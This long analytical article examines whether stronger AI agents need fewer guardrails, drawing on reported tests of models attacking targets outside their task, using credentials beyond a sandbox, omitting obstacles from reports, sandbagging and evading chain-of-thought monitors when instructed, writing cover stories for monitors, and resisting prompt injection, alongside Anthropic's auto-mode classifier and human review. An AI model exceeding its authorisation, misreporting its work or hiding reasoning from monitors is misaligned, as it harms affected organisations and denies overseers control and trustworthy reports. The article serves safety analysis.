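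Clearer instructions helped a great deal. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's report, gives a lower figure for this test, with Astra attacking targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This strongly supports Anthropic's advice to state boundaries, although an agent that misbehaved in 2 of every 500 jobs would still cause a serious problem within weeks at a large company.

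AISI's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it rightly believes its environment is simulated, the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one. But in earlier real incidents, models from another developer wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they exceeded their permissions. A model's belief that it is in a simulation therefore does little to protect real systems.

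One such incident happened at AISI, which ran a security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI, AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but hadn't told them explicitly how they could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

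AISI's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Both organisations gave Sol and Astra very hard security tasks and an opportunity to attack something outside the assignment. In OpenAI's test, Sol took the opportunity more than half the time and Astra never did. In AISI's test, Astra took it far more often than Sol. The targets were different, and Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut but not the other. Restraint varied so much between these two similar tests that a company can't assume either result applies to its own database.

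The launch announcement on its own gave a one-sided impression. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement said Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, but left out the independent findings. OpenAI did publish those findings in the system card.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

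After the improvement from Sol to Astra, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. GPT-6.1 fell short of OpenAI's standard, but this doesn't establish that it was worse than GPT-6. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release over these shortcomings while competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers.

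OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This partly reverses an earlier gain, since Sol had misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests.

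The models' ability kept improving over the same period. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building and expected no model to break into in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had also broken in on every run it finished, but more slowly and at greater cost, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So OpenAI's model became a more efficient attacker from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, but did not become noticeably more restrained.

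Mowshowitz thinks that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to get harder over time. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 did, which supports his view that tests are becoming more misleading. This makes an unchanged score less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it isn't being tested.

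### Why a stronger model can need firmer limits

Scaffolding that compensates for a model's weakness becomes unnecessary once the model can do what its developers assumed it couldn't. Some permission limits also rely on the model being unable to do something, and they stop working when a better model can do it, even though they are still needed.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company built a service that runs agents for its customers. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same environment that held the credentials for other systems. An attacker only had to plant an instruction that persuaded Claude to read those credentials, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

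Anthropic decided that the obvious remedy, issuing credentials that allow very little, wasn't enough, because it assumes that Claude can't do much with a limited credential, and "Claude is getting increasingly smart". Instead, it moved the credentials to where the agent's code can't reach them. For a code repository, the system uses the credential while setting up the environment, and Claude can then fetch and submit code without handling the credential. For other services, the credentials stay in a separate vault, and an intermediary program adds them to Claude's requests.

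The billing company could have the same problem with its read-only key. The administrator who issued it may have forgotten that it also opens an old backup of customer records. The mistake does no harm as long as the agent isn't good enough to find the backup, but the next model might find it while looking for the cause of the double charges. If an intermediary holds the key and passes on only queries about payments, the agent can't read the backup, however capable it is. The company still has to choose those queries carefully, since the agent can do anything the intermediary allows.

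In the formula for weighing a safeguard, the loss L can therefore grow while the error rate p falls. A new model may try to exceed its permissions less often than an older one but, because it is more capable, can do more damage when it tries.

A harness that offered the model only the tools that belong to its assigned skill would have prevented many of the over-privileged choices in FORTIS's tool task. Technical limits would have helped much less with the errors in choosing skills, because no simple program can decide which skill a vague request calls for. A company can avoid some of those errors by setting permissions for each job in advance. For example, an agent that answers questions about a mailbox doesn't need a skill that deletes messages.

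Limits can also fail. Help Net Security reports that in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests, after a configuration mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may be needed to prevent harm from models like Astra, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Stronger models may therefore need both more limits and better ones.

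OpenAI has added limits to its models even though it has more evidence than anyone else about how restrained they are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, yet the company introduced stricter isolation for its internal work on the model. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. Bloomberg reports that the company cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them in the autumn.

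### Could better training replace the limits?

There is a reasonable case that better-trained models will need technical limits less often. OpenAI regards a model's own alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and believes nothing can substitute for it. Many boundaries are also hard to enforce technically. A program can stop an agent from issuing refunds above $500, but it can't easily tell whether a smaller refund is one the company would have wanted. Limits strict enough to prevent every such mistake would also prevent much of the agent's useful work.

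Astra's results provide some support for the claim. It caused far fewer unauthorised outcomes than Sol in office software, and it is better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 of these attacks on both models. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 27 per cent of scenarios against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. This is a large improvement for one generation, but a company whose agent reads messages from strangers shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone.

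The evidence would be more convincing if outside testers found the same improvement over several releases, particularly on vague requests. So far, AISI's results contradict OpenAI's, and the releases after Astra have not shown steady progress. The tests would also have to be hard for the model to recognise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

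A company can collect some of the best evidence itself by recording every action that a permission limit blocks. Suppose an agent with the read-only key tried to change a record in 40 of 10,000 jobs with the old model and in 2 of 10,000 with the new one. The company would know that the new model tries to exceed this limit far less often on the company's jobs. It would not know how the agent would behave if it had full rights, or if an outsider planted an instruction designed for the new model.

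Even then, the company would have no reason to remove the read-only key, because an agent that investigates double charges doesn't need to change any records. The limit barely affects the agent's work, so it is worth keeping even if the risk it guards against is very small. Better behaviour is a stronger reason to relax limits that regularly block useful work. If a ban on issuing refunds often blocks the agent, and a clerk nearly always approves the refunds it proposes, the company could let it issue those under $50 and keep the ban for larger amounts.

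## Human review: what is dropped and what changes form

If the billing company lets its agent issue refunds under $50, a clerk no longer approves each one beforehand. Someone may still go through the week's refunds on Friday, or a second model may check each refund before the money goes out. People who say that a new model needs less supervision rarely specify which checks they mean, and the phrase covers at least four changes:

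| Change | Example at the billing company |
|---|---|
| Fewer approvals per action | The agent runs commands without an engineer accepting each one |
| Fewer reviews of finished work | Nobody reads the repair to the billing program before it goes live |
| Longer runs between checks | The engineer looks in after three hours instead of ten minutes |
| Checking by another model | A classifier accepts or blocks each command in the engineer's place |

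The company could make any one of these changes without the others. Replacing the engineer with a classifier doesn't reduce supervision if the classifier catches as much as the engineer did. Anthropic has made all four changes in its own work.

### From approval prompts to a classifier

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In July 2026, Cat Wu told Willison that when the product came out with Claude Sonnet 3.7, she read every prompt extremely carefully and often refused. Almost everyone at Anthropic now uses auto mode, which the company adopted internally in January and released publicly in March. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar said he didn't even remember pressing the button to allow an action.

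In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A classifier judges the rest, including most shell commands and web requests. Its fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons before making the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

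Anthropic tested the two stages on its employees' real commands, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent "the honest number" because it comes from things Claude really tried to do. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent.

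In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but was wrong about consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guard models on pairs of cases in which the operation was the same but the authorisation differed. Three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs, so a company that builds its own classifier has to choose the model carefully. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed most risky actions when permissions were deliberately ambiguous.

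Anthropic's own example of a success involves the same kind of judgement. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked this because the role didn't match the request.

### How much supervision the prompts provided

The prompts that auto mode removes provided little human supervision. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But when Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session in the experiment described earlier, the classifier caught far more of these commands than people did.

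Judging by Anthropic's figures, having both a person and a classifier review every command would probably catch few more than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only about 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed.

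Many users had also switched off some of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the rule was often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission checks. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so for many users it adds a check.

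Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4 per cent. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If each mode produced 6 harmful sessions, but the monitoring flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 in auto mode, the rates would be 6 and 2.4 per cent even though auto mode had not prevented any harm.

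The independent prompt injection tests give clearer evidence that a reviewing model can help. OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. No attack succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but so few succeeded without it that this test can't show how much the classifier added.

Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably lose protection by switching to auto mode. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, which is a permission limit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual approval remained the starting mode when developers ran Claude Code from a script or built it into other software,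 and in the configuration for organisations covered by the US health privacy law.

### Who reviews the code

An engineer who accepts every command can still read the finished code before it goes live. Anthropic has started to give up some of this review too, but more slowly. Wu told Willison that the company was moving towards a world in which "humans don't need to be in the loop". One reason to want this is the volume of code. Claude Tag, an agent that works from the company's chat channels, produces 65 per cent of the product engineering team's code changes.

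An automated reviewer checks every change to Claude Code and often does most of the reviewing. For critical parts of the product, a named person called a code owner must also read and approve the change. The system prompt is one of these parts, so a code owner has to approve even the deletion of instructions that a new model doesn't need. For the outer layers of the product, the automated reviewer increasingly works alone.

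Wu said it had taken more than six months to get this far. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then looked for files in which the automated reviewer caught every issue, and stopped having people review those. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team works out how the reviewer could have caught it and adds the change to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer must pass.

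This is a much better reason to drop a check than a new model's reputation, because the team compared the automated reviewer with people on the same code. But how much a perfect record shows depends on the number of known issues, which Wu didn't give. If the reviewer caught all of 50, it could still miss up to about 6 per cent of such issues in general. The test also covered only issues that somebody had found, so a security flaw that both the human reviewers and the automated one overlooked wouldn't have counted as a miss.

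Once people stop reading the code, the team loses its comparison and learns mainly from incidents. These reveal a crashed program quickly but may not reveal a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. A company could keep some of the comparison by having people review a random sample of the changes that passed automated review. If 2 per cent of those changes contain a serious fault, a person who carefully reads 50 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty change.

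People also have to build trust again when a new model arrives. Willison said he knew from experience which simple jobs he could leave to Opus 4.8 without close review, but not how to build the same trust in Fable quickly. Wu's answer was to run all the team's tests on each new model and make sure it does better than the last. That protects against old mistakes coming back, but a new model may also make new mistakes, which tests based on past incidents are poorly suited to finding. A company without Anthropic's collection of tests might reasonably review more work just after a release, then less once it has seen the results.

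### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The growth described earlier concerns only the longest 0.1 per cent of turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined or people had returned to more narrowly defined work after the holidays.

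Users who let the agent run don't necessarily stop supervising it. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder considered the increase small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the data, because the interruption rate doesn't show whether users who didn't interrupt were watching. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

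Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Because results improved as interventions fell, this is some of the best evidence in the study that people can safely intervene less. However, the data come from people who build the product, and the success ratings came from Claude itself.

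The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. If an agent asks at the right moments, the engineer can safely leave it alone for longer. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

For agents built by its customers, Anthropic could analyse only individual actions (tool calls). In a sample of 998,481 of them, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

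Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the work afterwards. The study also covers only one company's models up to early 2026, and nearly half of the customers' tool calls were for software engineering, where programmers can run code to see whether it works. Checking an answer in law or medicine may take as much expertise as producing it, so the habit of letting agents run and then inspecting the result may not work in those fields.

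### Average success and reliability

An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how long it can work unsupervised. METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do, is usually given for 50 per cent success. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes for 50 per cent success, but only about 27 minutes for 80 per cent.

METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

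success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50 per cent horizon and s is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the result is one half. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 imply that s is about 0.58. If the same curve held for easier tasks, the horizon for 95 per cent success would be about two minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, but a manager who hears "five hours" and stops checking the agent's work until the afternoon has misunderstood the number.

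The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons may be smaller than it looks. METR (2026) explains that errors in its estimates of task length probably make the 80 per cent horizon too low and, for the most capable models, the 50 per cent horizon too high. One correction would lower leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR considers anything from no reduction to 60 per cent possible. After a 30 per cent reduction, Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon would still be more than seven times its 80 per cent horizon.

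A failed task isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, and recommends examining everything the agent did during a task as well as the result. An agent that gives up on the double charges has failed, but it does the company less harm than one that deletes a table while finding the cause.

Reviewers also need to know where failures will occur. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that overall reliability scores rose only slightly in two years, measured this partly through outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate (2p − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

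Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of billing request and succeed 80 per cent of the time overall. The first always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at the other two, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in four out of five attempts at every kind, so its consistency is 0.36. The clerk needs to check only the two difficult kinds from the first agent, but everything from the second. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested.

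An inconsistent agent would be easier to supervise if it could tell when it had made a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task. In recent models, confidence matched the average success rate noticeably better than in earlier ones. But to choose what to check, the clerk needs the agent to be less confident about the answers it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence every time, and is right 80 per cent of the time, doesn't help with that. On this measure, recent models had generally improved at customer service tasks but not at general assistant tasks, where some of the newest did worse than earlier models.

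A company therefore has better grounds in customer service than in open-ended research for letting an agent decide when to bring in a person. Each set of tasks used only one scaffold, and another might have given different results. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

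### Rare errors and inattentive reviewers

Keeping a person in place doesn't guarantee that the person will notice a rare error. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay based largely on industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that are left over, including taking over when the automation fails. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also lose the skills they need to take over.

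Later experiments supported her concern about attention when people had several tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people perform several flight simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, a lapse researchers call automation complacency. They did well when watching the gauges was their only task. An engineer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else is in much the same position as the people doing several tasks.

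Anthropic's testers fit this pattern, catching fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The model's ability didn't change during the session, so a long run of harmless prompts seems to have been enough to make the testers less careful. A better model would produce longer runs of harmless prompts, so its reviewer may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

This supports asking people to make fewer but more important decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than danger, but they show that people still read the plans. The billing company could ask its engineer to approve a plan for repairing the double charges and then read the finished repair, instead of approving 80 commands in between.

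Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its own measurements and the older research both support this advice, although Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in opposing such a rule. Neither supports removing people from decisions they make rarely and carefully.

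Bainbridge's point about lost skills is harder to address by changing the prompts. Someone who hasn't written a billing query for a year may approve a wrong one despite reading every line. Anthropic's code owners avoid some of this skill loss because they remain responsible for a particular part of the product. A company that keeps a human reviewer should also have that person keep doing some of the work.

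### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Agents produce far more activity than people can read. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* cites a researcher who analysed the incident and concluded that people can't realistically monitor agents without more AI. Developers therefore use other models to read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor that reads the reasoning may discover a plan before the agent carries it out.

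In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in GPT-6 Astra's system card, as quoted by The Stack. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on ability tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

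In these tests, OpenAI told Astra to hide, so the results show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. But as the model gets better at hiding misbehaviour, a low count of observed misbehaviour becomes weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

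OpenAI's replay of its staff's past tasks produced 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. Suppose the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45 per cent of Astra's. The real totals would be about 81 and 76, so the two models would have misbehaved almost equally often, and the number of missed cases would have risen from 8 to 42. These catch rates are invented, and the true ones could be much closer together, but anyone who wants to cut supervision because the flags have halved needs to know the true rates.

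OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring of models' thoughts to keep getting harder. He had co-written a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintended. The company disputes a report that a new technique may have made the model's thinking less transparent.

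The technique, called looped Transformers, runs a model's calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it produces any text. Safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

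Unreleased models may be even harder to monitor. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

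Mills doesn't name these people or give any measurements, so readers can't tell how often the models do this or in what kind of test. Her report is still worth taking seriously because it describes a trend that OpenAI has also measured in a released model, and because employees have little to gain financially from delaying their employers' products. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

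Some kinds of monitoring still work when a model's reasoning is hidden. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but never the agent's explanations. Anthropic designed it this way so that a persuasive but false justification couldn't affect the decision. If the agent tries to delete the payment records, the classifier can block the command whatever the agent wrote beforehand.

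This works only if the harm is visible in the action. Suppose the agent repairs the double charges but introduces a subtle fault that lets some customers see each other's invoices. Every command looks like ordinary programming. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning might find a remark about the fault, but if the model no longer writes such remarks, the company has to find the fault in the code itself. It then has a reason to review the finished code more closely than before, even if the model makes fewer mistakes.

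## Turning a prediction about a release into a forecast that can be scored

Nobody could show that the prediction "the next model will need fewer guardrails" was wrong. Someone who made it in April 2026 could have defended it by the end of July by pointing to Claude Code's system prompt, which Anthropic had cut by over 80 per cent. A critic could have pointed to Fable 5's classifiers, which blocked far more than those on earlier Claude models. Even if nothing had changed, the speaker could have said that companies no longer needed their guardrails but hadn't realised it yet, or that the prediction was about a later model.

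The prediction is hard to score partly because of the word "need." Anyone can observe whether a company removes a safeguard, but companies sometimes remove safeguards they need and keep ones they don't. A checkable prediction has to be about what somebody will do or measure.

### Settling the details in advance

A forecast requires a resolution criterion, which is an observation, chosen in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. For a prediction about guardrails, the forecaster has to settle at least seven details:

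| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Which model | The first Fable model that Anthropic releases to the public after Fable 5.2 |
| Which kind of guardrail | Misuse classifiers |
| Whose deployment | Anthropic's own products: claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |
| Compared with what | At least 30 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.2 |
| By what date | 30 June 2027 |
| Judged by whom | Anthropic, in its announcement or system card |
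| With what probability | 65 per cent |

Anthropic has published this kind of figure before. According to Help Net Security, the 55 per cent fall in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 came from early testing in the same three products. The forecaster also has to decide how to score the forecast if Anthropic releases the model without a comparison. The simplest rule is to count that as a failed forecast and choose a probability that allows for it.

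Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on which earlier version the new model is compared with. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. A forecast of "fewer errors than before" would have been correct if scored against the August model but not the October version.

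How much Mythos 5.2 improved in Anthropic's tests depends on which model it is compared with. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping from it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. That is about a seventh of the Mythos 5.1 rate but almost the same as the Opus 5.5 rate.

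A criterion should also exclude changes that could easily be due to chance. On MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle mental health situations, Luna's score fell from 51.73 to 48.68 between the two October versions. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's was similar, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3 per cent of the time, but it could easily produce a gap of one point.

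People can disagree even about which model a forecast refers to. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", as quoted by the newsletter LifeArchitect.ai. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. A forecast that the public would get Mythos by July could be scored as correct because Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model, or as wrong because Mythos Preview itself was never released to the public.

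The wording of the date matters too. "Anthropic will release the model by 30 June" would have come true, but "the public will be able to use the model on 30 June" would not have, because Anthropic's suspension of the model lasted until 1 July.

Whether a forecast is about what a company announces or about what works depends on who judges it. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a stricter version of its chatbot. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a ban on romantic language and on implying that the chatbot has feelings. Two months later, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had found that the guardrails weren't working as described. A forecast that OpenAI would introduce stricter limits for teenagers would have come true in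 August, but a forecast that the limits would pass an outside test would have failed in October.

Forecasting sites encourage people to split such claims into separate statements. On Manifold, where users bet play money, *Which of the following will be true about the rumored "Claude Mythos"?* did this for rumours about the model. One copy of the page shows a 68 per cent chance that Anthropic would release it under that name, and a 49 per cent chance that it would be available only on the Max plan, Anthropic's most expensive consumer subscription, or through the programming interface for developers. These statements are much better than a slogan, but traders could still disagree about whether "release" means the limited preview in April or the public launch in June, and whether access for a few selected partners counts as access through the programming interface.

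### Jones's April advice, part by part

Jones gave no release date, percentage or probability in his own description of the episode. The details come from summaries of the recording, some of them AI-generated, which may make him sound more or less certain than he was.

| What Jones said, according to the summaries | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos would launch in the coming weeks, possibly the next month | Selected partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June | Right about the preview, too vague about the public release |
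| Security researchers would get access before the public | They did | Right, but already under way |
| At first, access would probably require the Max plan, at about $200 a month | No subscription gave access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 wasn't limited to Max | Wrong |
| 30 to 50 per cent of a typical procedural prompt might become unnecessary | Anthropic cut one prompt by over 80 per cent | Right direction, but the figure can't be scored |
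| Software teams were moving towards a single check at the end | Anthropic reduced human review but kept several checks | Too vague |
| Fixed constraints would survive new models | Developers kept theirs and added more | Right, but almost true by definition |

The public release came 69 days after the episode, and people can disagree about whether ten weeks still counts as "the coming weeks". *Claude Mythos Forces AI Stack Simplification Now*, an AI-generated summary, says the release "could" come as early as the next month, which no outcome can contradict. If Jones had given a 70 per cent chance of a public release by 31 May, he would have been clearly wrong, but his listeners would have learned more from the forecast.

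Jones deserves some credit on access. In *Claude Mythos and the Simplification Imperative*, he says Anthropic was letting security researchers try the model first to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, then did roughly this on a larger scale. It began with 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to MythOS, an unrelated knowledge platform that tracks the model because they share a name. But Jones also advised listeners to consider paying for the Max plan, which would not have given them access in April. When Fable 5 came out, *Behold Mythos!* listed it on professional and enterprise plans.

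Jones didn't foresee that the public version would come with classifiers or that Anthropic would withdraw it three days later. Hardly anyone could have predicted the withdrawal, but it shows a risk in his advice to simplify early. If the billing company had deleted its old instructions and moved its agent to Fable 5 on 9 June, it would have had to go back to a weaker model on 12 June, and that model might still have needed those instructions. A company that follows Jones's advice should keep the old prompt until it is sure it won't need the old model.

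Jones's 30 to 50 per cent figure is hard to score, though it looks like the most precise part of his advice. According to one summary of his episode, that share of a prompt "may become unnecessary" once a model is two or three times more capable. Another summary drops the "may" and tells readers to expect to delete that share. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is twice as capable, so nobody can establish whether the condition was met. Anthropic's cut was also to a single prompt, which may not be typical.

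The 80 per cent cut is above the range he predicted, so a generous judge would score his forecast as right and a strict one would score it as wrong. The cut supports his general expectation that long prompts would shrink, but it is weaker evidence for his claim that Mythos would be the cause, since Opus 4.8 got the short prompt too.

*Claude Mythos Forces AI Stack Simplification Now* quotes Jones as saying of verification that "we are moving toward a point" where one final check covers everything. He gave no date, so the prediction can't be proven wrong. Anthropic is only partway there, since people still approve changes to critical parts of Claude Code.

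Jones could have made this part scoreable by predicting, for example, that by the end of 2026 Anthropic would no longer require a person to approve any change to Claude Code. By November, that forecast would have looked likely to fail.

### Altman's promise to relax ChatGPT's restrictions

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems, had new tools and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Unlike Jones, who expected a more capable model to make instructions unnecessary, Altman was predicting that better safeguards would remove the need for restrictions.

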